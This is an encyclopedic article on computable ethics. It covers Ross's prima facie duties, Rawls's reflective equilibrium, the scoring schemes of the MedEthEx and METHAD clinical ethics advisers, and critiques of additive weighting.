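# Prima facie duties and reflective equilibrium in computable ethics

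## Duties that can be overridden, and the method of reflective equilibrium

Computable ethics, a part of machine ethics, is the attempt to state moral reasoning precisely enough for a computer to carry it out. Much of the work draws on two ideas from twentieth-century moral philosophy. The first, which the British philosopher W. D. Ross put in its standard form in 1930, is that people have several duties, none of them absolute, and must weigh them afresh whenever they conflict. The second is that people improve their moral views by adjusting general principles and judgements about cases to each other until the two fit. The American philosopher John Rawls worked on this idea from 1951 onwards and later named it reflective equilibrium. Neither man was writing about machines. Ross denied that any general rule settles conflicts between duties, and Rawls remarked in passing that there are no mechanical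 methods for discovering moral principles.

### Ross's duties

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) rejected two simple theories of what a person should do when duties conflict, because neither matched what people think when they face such a conflict. The first was Immanuel Kant's view that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, have no exceptions. The second was ideal utilitarianism, the view of G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, where good includes more than pleasure.

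Ross gives the example of a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but who could help the victims of a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Nearly everyone agrees that he should help. Under Kant's theory, as Ross read it, he may not break his promise. Under Moore's theory he should break it, because helping brings about more good than keeping the appointment. Ross agreed with Moore that the man should help, but rejected Moore's explanation. Ross held that the man has both a duty to keep his promise and a duty to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances the duty to relieve distress is "more of a duty".

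Ross used a numerical example to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and that another act would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom the agent has promised nothing, with all other effects equal. An ideal utilitarian must recommend breaking the promise for the sake of one unit. Ross thought that only a much larger gap could justify it. Utilitarians answer that the other effects are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in promises (a gain of *x*) and breaking one weakens it (a loss of *y*), so the true comparison is 1,000 + *x* against 1,001 − *y*. Ross replied by supposing that the immediate good of the second act is 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, where *z* is positive but arbitrarily small. Its net good is then 1,000 + *x* + *z*, and the utilitarian must again recommend breaking the promise, this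 time for the sake of *z*. The argument is strong but not decisive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), a utilitarian can still count a broken promise as bad in itself and include that badness in the sum.

Ross sorted the duties by the circumstances that give rise to them, and arrived at seven:

- fidelity, the duty to keep promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that a person makes by entering a conversation;
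- reparation, the duty to make good a wrong one has done;
- gratitude, the duty to return services that others have done for one;
- justice, the duty to bring people's happiness into line with their merit;
- beneficence, the duty to improve the condition of others;
- self-improvement, the duty to improve one's own virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others.

He did not claim that the list was complete or final, and a few pages later he shortened it. He treated justice and self-improvement as ways of producing good, so they fall under a broad duty of beneficence, which leaves five basic duties. Everyday obligations often combine several of these. The obligation to obey the law, for instance, rests partly on gratitude for what one's country has given, partly on the implicit promise that residents make by staying, and partly on the good that laws do.

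Ross called these prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, and would be the agent's duty if it were not also of another such kind. The all-things-considered duty, which Ross called "duty proper" or "actual duty", is what the agent ought to do once every relevant duty is given its due weight. Ross apologised for the Latin phrase for two reasons. It suggests a special sort of duty, when it refers to something that bears on duty. It also suggests a first appearance that may prove false, when the man's promise to his friend is a fact about his situation and continues to count. Many philosophers now say "pro tanto" (to that extent) instead.

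Ross compared the distinction to the physics of moving bodies. Each force on a body tends to move it in one direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces together. Similarly, one component of an act's nature can tend to make it right, but whether it is right depends on its whole nature. An outweighed duty therefore does not disappear. The man who stops at the accident should feel compunction, though not shame, about his friend, and he acquires a duty to make it up to him somehow.

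### Why Ross left conflicts to judgement

On Ross's account, the right act is the one, of all those open to the agent, with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Ross supplied no units for measuring this balance. Although he took good to exist in definite amounts, he thought that nobody could confidently say how much there was. He could also see no general rules for estimating the relative stringency of duties.

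Ross did offer some rough guidance. Promises, reparation and gratitude carry a great deal of weight, and non-maleficence is more binding than beneficence, which is why people generally do not think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. The ranking is not fixed, however. Promise-keeping normally comes before benevolence, but it gives way when the promise is trivial and the good at stake is very great, as in the accident example. For anything further, Ross relied on a line from Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception".

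Ross thought that the general principles of duty are self-evident to a mature person who attends to them, much as the axioms of arithmetic are. But he thought that a verdict on a particular act is at best a probable opinion. It is not self-evident, since people are unsure about an act that has something for it and something against it. It also does not follow from the principles, since no further principle takes a person from "right in this respect, wrong in that" to "right on the whole". Ross compared such a verdict to a judgement about a poem, where a reader who has noted each beauty and each defect still cannot deduce how beautiful the poem is. Whoever acts on the verdict therefore takes a moral risk. Careful reflection makes the right act more likely, and Ross thought people must be content with that.

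In 1971 Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no reasonable way of weighing them is only "half a conception", because it leaves people without a means of rational discussion exactly where they disagree. His own theory of justice puts its principles in strict order, so that basic liberties come before the distribution of wealth whatever the amounts involved. A strict order is easy to apply and would be easy to program. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the possibility that a massive benefit to the worst-off people might justify a trivial violation of someone's rights, which a strict order would rule out. Anyone who thinks that it might has a reason to accept Ross's theory despite its lack of a fixed ranking.

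Judgement is also needed before the weighing. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a contemporary critic of Ross, imagined a man who promises to replace a string on a friend's violin. Before he does so, the friend falls ill and can never play again. Most people think that the promise no longer binds, and Pickard-Cambridge held that Ross's theory implies that it still does. Ross replied that one must use some common sense in interpreting the promise, since both men took for granted that the violin would be of use. The reply is reasonable, but it means that someone has to decide whether a duty applies before weighing it.

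Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed a shorter list of this kind for medical ethics in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Its four principles are respect for the patient's autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, and their approach is called principlism. Beneficence and non-maleficence are also on Ross's list. Justice here concerns the fair distribution of benefits and burdens in health care more than the matching of happiness to merit, and autonomy is not a separate duty among Ross's seven. As with Ross's duties, no principle is absolute. A doctor whose patient refuses a useful drug has to weigh the patient's right to decide against the harm the refusal will do, and she cannot determine from the list alone which matters more.

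### Reflective equilibrium

Ross's method was to treat the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. He accepted that some of these convictions may be illusions, but held that we should reject one only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. He thought it absurd to give up a firm conviction merely because a theory required it. Reflective equilibrium starts from the same convictions but allows us to revise them more readily to fit a theory.

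The idea first appeared in the philosophy of logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked how anyone could justify the rules of inference. He answered that a rule is justified if it fits the particular inferences people accept, and a particular inference is justified if it fits the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, people may have to give up either one. Someone who expects red at roulette after a long run of black may drop that inference when he sees that it breaks rules that account for many other inferences he accepts. Goodman did not use the term "reflective equilibrium".

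A few years earlier, Rawls (1951) had proposed something related for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He first defined competent judges as people of at least normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, keep an open mind, and can imagine the interests of others as if those interests were their own. He did not define them by the principles they hold, because he wanted to use their verdicts as evidence for principles, and defining them that way would have made the argument circular. He then counted a competent judge's verdict as a considered judgement only if it met further conditions. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict, must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak, and must feel certain. The conflict of interests must be actual, not hypothetical, and other competent judges must mostly agree. The judge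 also must not have reached the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles, because a principle cannot be fairly tested on verdicts that it produced.

Rawls called the next step explication. An explication is a set of principles that any competent person could apply, intelligently and consistently, to the same cases and reach the same verdict in each as the considered judgements. The only thing that counts against it is a case where it yields no verdict or one that conflicts with the judges'. Rawls was explicit that an explication is not a theory of what causes the judgements. For his purposes, it made no difference whether the judges had reached them by intuition, feeling or upbringing. He regarded explication as a promising heuristic for finding principles that one could then hope to justify.

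In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls introduced the name "reflective equilibrium" and a freer procedure. Considered judgements are now those a person makes with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well, which means being reasonably informed, not frightened or upset, and having nothing to gain. These judgements are only provisional fixed points. If an attractive principle conflicts with one of them, the person may amend the principle or give up the judgement, and keeps adjusting until principles and judgements agree. The word "equilibrium" covers both the resulting state and the process of reaching it. Beisbart and Brun (2024) distinguish the two in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* They add that an account of the process may simply reconstruct, after the fact, how someone could have reached the state by a series of adjustments, rather than prescribe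 how to conduct an inquiry.

Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium differ mainly in how much a person's views may change. In the narrow version, she finds principles that match her initial judgements and merely smooths out irregularities. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as theories of what persons are or how societies work. Her views may then shift radically. Rawls drew the distinction in 1971 but did not name it until a paper published in 1975.

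Norman Daniels made the wide version the standard one. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), he objected to the common picture of a moral theory as two tiers, a set of judgements and a set of principles that generate them. He argued that with only two tiers, the question of which theory to accept is intractable unless one gives the judgements special authority. He added a third tier of background theories, which must support the principles on grounds at least partly independent of the judgements that the principles already fit. Otherwise a person could count the same conviction twice, once as direct evidence for a principle and again through a background theory that supports it.

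Daniels later illustrated, in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, how a judgement can change. Many people begin by thinking that rationing medical care by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race, since both traits seem morally irrelevant. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race. Applied over whole lifetimes, a rule that treats the old and the young differently need not leave one person worse off than another, whereas a rule that treats races differently does. Some people conclude that age rationing may be acceptable under some conditions, so they have to revise both their original judgement and their principle about irrelevant traits.

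Mikhail (2011) argues in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that commentators wrongly treat reflective equilibrium as a single notion. In his view, Rawls's 1951 account differs significantly from that of 1971, and Daniels's version of the narrow and wide distinction departs from Rawls's own, which was partly a claim about psychology. In 1951 Rawls excluded hypothetical cases, which philosophers who use the later method rely on constantly. He wanted verdicts on which competent judges agree, whereas the later method works on the views of whoever is deliberating. He also considered only verdicts on particular conflicts of interest, but by the mid-1970s, according to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he accepted considered judgements at every level of generality.

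These details matter because early work in machine ethics drew on the 1951 article. Anderson and Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist, cite it in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) as the inspiration for programs they had built a few years before. They describe Rawls's approach as generalising from intuitions about cases, testing the result on further cases, and repeating this until the principle agrees with intuition. They call it reflective equilibrium, a term that does not occur in the 1951 article. In their description, only the principle is adjusted and the intuitions stay fixed, which is close to explication and far from the wide method.

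Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that reflective equilibrium amounts to little more than reshuffling one's prejudices, and Peter Singer has pressed a similar worry since the 1970s. The wide method partly answers this objection, since an outside theory can expose a prejudice that merely making one's beliefs consistent would preserve. But the wider the method becomes, the less guidance it gives. Beisbart and Brun consider the charge that it says no more than "consider all the reasons and resolve conflicts as seems best". They answer that a more specific account can escape this charge by stating how a person should adjust her commitments when they clash with a theory. A programmer needs such an account, and *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) offers one as a formal model.

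### What "computable" asks for

Making a way of moral thinking computable requires a finite description of each case, in terms fixed beforehand, and a procedure that reaches an answer from that description in a finite number of steps. Ross gives reasons to doubt that either can be supplied. He held that any act has countless effects and indefinitely many correct descriptions, and that no element in its nature can be dismissed as irrelevant without being examined. He also denied that there is a rule for getting from the duties to the verdict. The Andersons regard the lack of such a rule as the major drawback of his theory. They argue that intuition is no use to a machine and also serves people badly, since people may have no intuition, differing intuitions, or one that favours their own interests.

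Particularists go further than Ross and hold that moral judgement does not depend on a suitable set of moral principles, which generalists deny. They usually argue from holism about reasons, the view that a feature that favours an act in one case may count against it, or be irrelevant, in another.

A program can match an ethicist in more than one way, so separate tests are useful. The least demanding test is whether the program reaches the same verdicts. Rawls's explication sets this standard, requiring the same answer in each case over a stated range. The range matters because a program may agree with ethicists on every case its designers thought of and fail on one they didn't.

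A harder test is whether the program reaches those verdicts for the same reasons. Moore and Ross both say the man should help at the accident, but they give different reasons, and one of them is wrong. If a utilitarian counts broken promises as evils in the sum, the two theories may agree over a very wide range of cases, so matching verdicts cannot show which theory a program embodies, or whether it embodies either. The reasons also matter in practice, because a program that outputs "help" and discards the promise loses the information that the man now owes his friend an apology. Rawls could ignore the causes of a judgement because he was looking for principles to justify, but anyone who wants to know whether a machine reasons as an ethicist does has to examine them.

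The last test is whether the program changes a principle or gives up a verdict when an ethicist would. Explication does not cover this, because it holds the judgements fixed while fitting principles to them. In the earlier case of age and race, the people who changed their minds did so because everyone grows old, a fact about human lives that a program storing only cases, scores and verdicts cannot represent.

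## Scoring duties and adding up the scores

The most direct way to describe a moral problem to a computer is to put a number on everything that counts for or against each act, then add up the numbers. Utilitarians had this idea long before computers, and Jeremy Bentham called it "moral arithmetic". The Andersons also started with this approach. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure.

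For each person an act affects, JEREMY's user rates the pleasure on a five-level scale from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and its likelihood as very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the act with the highest total. An act that is very likely to cause one person great displeasure scores −1.6 for that person. If four other people are somewhat likely to be somewhat pleased, they add 2, which gives the act a positive total of 0.4.

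Anderson and colleagues think a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person could, but they reject it because in some conceivable cases it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They wanted a theory with several duties, like Ross's, and also the decision procedure he thought impossible. They still kept JEREMY's way of scoring, combining the intensity of a duty, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level at which an act satisfies or violates that duty.

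### Four refusals of treatment

MedEthEx, the program they built on this plan, advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a healthcare worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. The program uses three of the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress (non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy) and leaves out justice.

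An act scores between −2 and +2 on each duty. For non-maleficence, −2 means the act will probably lead to severe, preventable harm, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. Scores of −1 and +1 stand for lesser harm, and 0 means the act neither causes nor prevents harm. For beneficence, +2 means the act will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly, and −2 means the other act would have done so.

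Only three levels of the autonomy scale are used. Trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +1 if the worker believes that the decision is not fully autonomous, and +2 if she believes that it is. A fully autonomous decision requires sufficient understanding of the illness and of the consequences of refusing. It must also be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear. The levels 0 and −2 are unused because the dilemma always involves autonomy but never includes forcing treatment on anyone.

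With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, taking the right answers from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from their own team's ethicist:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. His long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication, so the decision is fully autonomous, and the worker should accept it.
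- A patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a medicine that could only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept this too, since so little is at stake.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The worker should try again.
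- A patient with a large benign growth on his face refuses simple and safe surgery. The growth has damaged his career and social life, and the doctor thinks that depression lies behind the refusal. The doctor should try again.

The program uses the duty differential, which is the preferred act's score on a duty minus the other act's score. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores −2 for non-maleficence, −2 for beneficence and +2 for autonomy, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. The differentials are −4, −4 and +3. A negative differential means that the duty favours the act the ethicists rejected.

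| Case | Ethicists' answer | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Virus medicine | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Facial surgery | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

### No fixed weights fit the four cases

Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights cannot capture how the duties relate to one another. A linear scheme gives each duty a fixed weight, multiplies each differential by its weight and adds up the results. If the weights are right, the total is above zero in every case, because the preferred act should always score higher. The article does not include a proof of their claim, but the published scores are enough to construct one.

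No weights of zero or more for non-maleficence (*n*), beneficence (*b*) and autonomy (*a*) fit both cases. The chemotherapy case requires 2*n* + 2*b* − 2*a* > 0, so *n* + *b* > *a*. The antibiotic case requires −4*n* − 4*b* + 3*a* > 0, so 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*). But if *n* + *b* > *a*, then 4(*n* + *b*) > 4*a*, so the two cases together require 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible unless *a* is negative.

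A negative weight for autonomy would be odd, since respecting the patient's wishes would then count against an act. The two remaining cases also rule it out. The virus case requires *a* > *b* and the surgery case requires 2*b* > *a*, so 2*b* > *b*. This means *b* is positive, and so is *a*, since it is larger. So no weights fit all four cases, whatever their sign.

Between the chemotherapy case and the antibiotic case, the score on each duty concerning the patient's health doubles from 2 to 4, but the autonomy score rises only by half, from 2 to 3. A sum that favours trying again in the chemotherapy case must therefore favour it more strongly in the antibiotic case. The ethicists instead favoured accepting the refusal in the antibiotic case, because they thought that a fully autonomous refusal is decisive.

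That diagnosis also suggests a repair. Suppose that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +5 instead of +2. This change, like the proof, is simple arithmetic on the published scores and not something that Anderson and colleagues propose. The autonomy differential in the antibiotic case becomes 5 − (−1) = 6, and the other three cases stay as they were. Weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 now fit everything:

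- antibiotic: −4 − 4 + 9 = 1
- virus medicine: 0 − 2 + 3 = 1
- chemotherapy: 2 + 2 − 3 = 1
- facial surgery: 0 + 4 − 3 = 1

With suitable weights, any score above +3 would work. The five-point scale is slightly too narrow. Even if the designers had used the unused level of −2 for pressing a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous, the differential would be 4, and the antibiotic case would require *a* > *n* + *b*, the reverse of what the chemotherapy case requires. Shrinking the health scales would also work, instead of stretching the autonomy scale. If severe harm and large benefits score 1.4 instead of 2, weights of 0.25, 1 and 1.2 fit the four cases.

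The repair also works for cases the program wasn't trained on. MedEthEx learned a rule from its four examples that covers all 18 cases. Under this rule, the worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and either some harm or a large loss of benefit is at stake. No weights reproduce the rule's answers in all 18 cases when accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +5, but weights of 11, 6 and 10 do when it scores +6. The claim that weights cannot express the relation between these duties is therefore true of the duties as Anderson and colleagues scored them, but this doesn't show that it is true of the duties themselves.

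### What the numbers would have to mean

The labels only put the levels in order, and scoring "fully autonomous" as +5 preserves that order just as well as scoring it +2. Adding the scores also requires knowing how far apart the levels are. Finishing positions in a race show who beat whom but not by how much, so nobody can work out a runner's average time from his positions.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, points out that adding values makes sense only on a ratio scale, where zero has a fixed meaning and one thing can be twice as good as another. Comparing two acts requires slightly less, because subtracting one act's score from the other's cancels out the zero point, and the weight accounts for the unit. Each step on a scale must still stand for the same amount, and the words "somewhat" and "very" don't establish that it does.

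The spacing could come from a measurement made independently of any moral verdict, such as months of life gained. That might work for some harms and benefits, although the same month may matter far more to one patient than to another. It is hard to think of a comparable measurement for respect for autonomy.

The other source is ethicists' own trade-offs. A designer could ask them how much harm a fully autonomous refusal outweighs, and space the levels accordingly. This is a sensible way to build a program, but if the designer chose the scale so that the sum would match certain verdicts, the match is no evidence that duties combine by addition. That evidence would have to come from new cases scored on the same scale, and a dilemma with only 18 possible cases leaves few to test.

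A rule made of thresholds avoids much of this difficulty. "Accept if the refusal is fully autonomous" gives the same result whether full autonomy scores 2, 5 or 500, because the threshold can change with the score. This is a better reason to prefer rules to weights here than that the weights fail on one arbitrary scale.

Scoring also requires the duties to be distinct, so that the same fact doesn't count twice. In the chemotherapy case, Anderson and colleagues count the patient's earlier death as a harm and the loss of a somewhat longer life as a missed benefit, though these look like the same loss. If the lost months counted only as a missed benefit, trying again would score 0, 2 and −2 against accepting, the same as in the virus case. No rule based on the scores, however complicated, could then recommend trying again in one case and accepting in the other.

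### Kagan's objection to adding

Even if someone solved all of these problems and produced a perfect scale for every duty, the duties might not combine by addition. In *The additive fallacy* (1988), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that moral philosophers tend to assume they do, often without noticing.

His targets were arguments that compare two cases alike in every respect but one. In the best known, James Rachels tried to show that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Rachels imagined two men, Smith and Jones, who each set out to drown a young cousin. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones arrives to find his cousin already drowning, and stands by and watches. Most people think Jones behaves just as badly as Smith. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in this case, and so doesn't matter in euthanasia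 or anywhere else.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan found that this step rests on two assumptions. The first is that if a factor matters at all, changing it while holding everything else constant will always change the moral status of the act. This depends on the second, that an act's status is the "net balance or sum" of what its separate factors contribute. If factors add up, each contributes the same amount wherever it occurs, so a single pair of cases is enough to measure it. Otherwise, the pair shows only the factor's effect in that setting.

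To see the gap, suppose the wrongness of causing or allowing a death is *m* + *kd*, where *m* depends on the motive, and *d* is 1 for killing and 0 for letting die. If *k* is a constant, Rachels is right, because Smith and Jones are equally guilty and *k* must therefore be zero. But *k* might also depend on the motive. It could be zero for people who want their victim dead for gain and large for a doctor acting out of mercy. Smith and Jones would then be equally bad, but killing could still be worse than letting die in a hospital, so Rachels's pair of cases cannot settle whether *k* is constant.

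In *Murdering an Accident Victim* (2018), Scott Hill argues that Smith and Jones are not alike enough for Rachels's argument to work. Jones could have either killed his cousin or let him die, but Smith could not have let his cousin die, because the cousin was in no danger until Smith attacked him. If Hill is right, Rachels's argument fails and doesn't force anyone to give up the view that moral factors add up. Kagan's general point still stands, however, because a flaw in one pair of cases is no positive reason to accept that view.

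Brown offers a more radical reply, starting from an example he takes from the philosopher Graham Oddie. On a view inspired by Kant, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. This is impossible if happiness and virtue each contribute a fixed amount, because happiness would have to contribute both a positive amount and a negative one. Stretching the scale doesn't help, because whatever numbers happiness and unhappiness get, the difference between them has the same sign for the virtuous and the vicious. This makes the example a much stronger challenge to adding than the four medical cases, where changing one score solved the problem.

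Brown answers that the problem is the choice of parts. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, in his technical sense, because each includes the weaker claim that she is virtuous or happy. Adding their values counts that shared part twice. In the extreme case, where a claim is joined to itself, the naive rule doubles its value. But joining a claim to itself changes nothing, so its value must equal its own double, which is possible only if the value is zero.

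Brown shows that for any values one gives to complete situations, there is a set of parts that do not overlap and whose values add up correctly. Take his values of 6 for virtuous and happy, 4 for virtuous and unhappy, 2 for vicious and unhappy, and 0 for vicious and happy. The parts are the four claims that the person is *not* in a given situation, and his formula gives each of them a value:

- not both virtuous and happy: −2
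- not both virtuous and unhappy: 0
- not both vicious and unhappy: 2
- not both vicious and happy: 4

If a person is virtuous and happy, the last three claims are true, so the total is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. If a person is vicious and happy, the first three are true, so the total is −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. The totals for the other two situations are also correct.

So addition is always available, but it can require scoring considerations that nobody weighs, such as "she is not both vicious and unhappy". Brown doesn't suggest otherwise. He claims only that the totals can match, and finds it very implausible that the values of these parts *explain* the value of the whole. A programmer can get matching totals for medical duties in the same way, by giving separate scores to combinations such as severe harm together with a fully autonomous refusal. With enough combinations, a sum will match any consistent set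 of verdicts. A program's agreement with the ethicists' verdicts is therefore no evidence that it reaches them for the ethicists' reasons.

Other philosophers have tried to keep the idea of weighing but replace the simple sum. In *Normative metaphysics for accountants* (2020), Barry Maguire and Justin Snedegar defend the view that reasons can be balanced, in response to cases where reasons overlap and so do not each add separate weight. The two entries for the lost months in the chemotherapy case seem to overlap in this way. In *How to modify the strength of a reason* (2022), Andrew Kernohan measures how far a reason supports a conclusion by the probability of the conclusion given the reason. His version allows considerations to depend on each other, so one that favours nothing by itself can still make another stronger or weaker. This answers Kagan by giving up fixed contributions, but it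 requires more data, since someone must estimate how the considerations interact.

The remaining case for plain addition is mostly that it is simple and matches the experience of being pulled in different directions. Ross's comparison of duties to forces suggests addition, since forces on a body add up, but he never claimed that the stringency of duties does. His remark that the rightness of an act depends on its whole nature fits Kagan's view better.

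### METHAD

METHAD, a later medical ethics adviser, kept the weights but added up the scores less strictly. Meier, Hein and colleagues built it at the Technical University of Munich and describe it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). To their knowledge, the only earlier attempt at a clinical ethics adviser was MedEthEx, which dealt with very few kinds of dilemma. They wanted METHAD to also handle cases involving children, advance directives, pregnancy, futile treatment and the withdrawal of life support.

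METHAD also uses principlism without the principle of justice. Meier and colleagues left it out because there is no agreed theory of how to distribute medical resources, and different health systems follow different theories. The user therefore decides whether a treatment costs too much.

The user describes a case with 20 parameters. Some concern the patient's present condition and what will happen without the treatment. For beneficence, the user estimates how much the treatment could add to the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely each gain is. A slider records whether the patient cares more about a longer life or a better one. For non-maleficence, the user answers matching questions about possible losses and the patient's willingness to take the risk.

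For autonomy, the user states whether the patient is an adult and picks one of four levels of decision-making capacity, from "not capable" to "fully capable". If capacity is impaired, the program also asks how well an advance directive applies to the situation, or how much a relative or other surrogate knows about the patient's wishes. If nobody knows the patient's wishes, METHAD is supposed to rely on expected benefits and harms alone.

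METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of labelled nodes joined by weighted links. It has 21 nodes and 54 links. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others stand for the principles. An increase in one node raises another if the link between them is positive and lowers it if the link is negative. For example, a patient's capacity to consent raises the node for autonomy, while a loss in quality of life lowers the node for non-maleficence.

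The network works in steps. At each step, every node multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the link, and adds up the products. It then passes the total through an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In symbols,

new value of node *i* = *S*(Σ *w*ⱼᵢ × *a*ⱼ),

where *a*ⱼ is the current value of node *j*, *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from *j* to *i*, and *S* is the curve. The steps repeat until the values settle. An output node then gives the recommendation, with 0 meaning strongly against the treatment and 1 strongly in favour. Anything from 0.5 upwards counts as approval.

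Because of the curve, the difference a factor makes depends on the total it is added to. On the logistic curve, a common choice, raising a total from 0 to 1 moves a node from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 3 to 4 moves it only from 0.95 to 0.98. An extra benefit therefore counts for little when the case for treatment is already very strong. This departs only partly from the fixed contributions that Kagan criticised. A single node can shrink a factor's effect but never reverse it, because a larger total always gives a larger value. To represent something like the Kantian view of happiness, a network needs several nodes in sequence, with links of opposite sign.

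A genetic algorithm chose the weights, rather than the team setting them by hand. It starts with a pool of random sets of weights, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the right answers, and combines them into new sets, occasionally changing weights at random. It stops when the results are good enough or no longer improve.

The right answers were harder to get. Meier and colleagues rejected court rulings, because law and ethics can differ, and public surveys, because no survey can convey the detail of a real case. They chose the kind of cases that clinical ethics committees decide, and took 69 from published collections so that one hospital's customs would not dominate. Where a book gave no solution, the team's ethicists entered the decision they thought a committee would most likely reach. METHAD is therefore designed to predict what committees recommend, and Meier and colleagues accept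 that committees can be wrong.

The team also made extra training cases by changing one value in an existing case and leaving the rest alone. Rachels used the same sort of pair, but the team used them more carefully, varying many different cases to find out in which combinations a factor matters.

To test the program, they trained it on two thirds of the cases and tried it on the remaining third, using three different splits and ten trained networks for each. On average it agreed with the textbooks and the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. The figures by type of case vary a good deal:

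| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

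These numbers are encouraging for so small a set of examples, but Meier and colleagues claim only a proof of concept and say the program would need hundreds more cases. The test set is a third of the 69 cases, or 23, so a single case shifts the test result by over four percentage points. The figure for mental health rests on only three cases. Agreement also depends on the cut-off. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists' answer is 0.6, even though it is closer to their answer than an output of 0.55 is to an answer of 1, which counts as right. The average distance between the program's output and the ethicists' answer, 0.23 in the test cases, is therefore a useful second measure. Both measures are hard to interpret without knowing how often clinical ethicists agree with one another.

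The weak result for futile treatment may be related to the missing principle. When a patient asks for treatment that doctors consider pointless, the argument often involves harm to other patients, which METHAD cannot take into account. This is only a guess, since there are only nine cases.

The most instructive failure concerned competent patients who refuse very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. At first, METHAD's score for treating them against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' score. Many training cases paired a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the network had not learned that autonomy can override this. As in the antibiotic case, a weighted sum has trouble with a consideration that is ordinarily one among several but is decisive when fully present.

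To correct this, the team added more variations in which autonomy decides the matter, and the figures for refusals are now the best in the table. In these cases, METHAD's support for treatment rises steeply as the medical benefits register, then falls below the cut-off once the patient's full capacity takes effect. So the principles behind its advice changed in response to a bad verdict, but only because people noticed the verdict was bad and chose new examples to correct it.

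### Critics of METHAD

The article appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* with an invitation to discuss whether anyone should use such a system. Meier, Hein and colleagues list 26 commentaries by individuals and groups on the project's web page, *METHAD*. Their reply, *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), separates concrete criticism of how they developed the program from the general question of whether hospitals should use such systems.

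In their commentary, *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) contrast METHAD with their own rival model, ADC (agent, deed and consequence), which considers the intentions and character of the people involved as well as their actions and the results. METHAD has no input for intentions. For instance, its inputs cover how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes, but not whether the surrogate stands to inherit.

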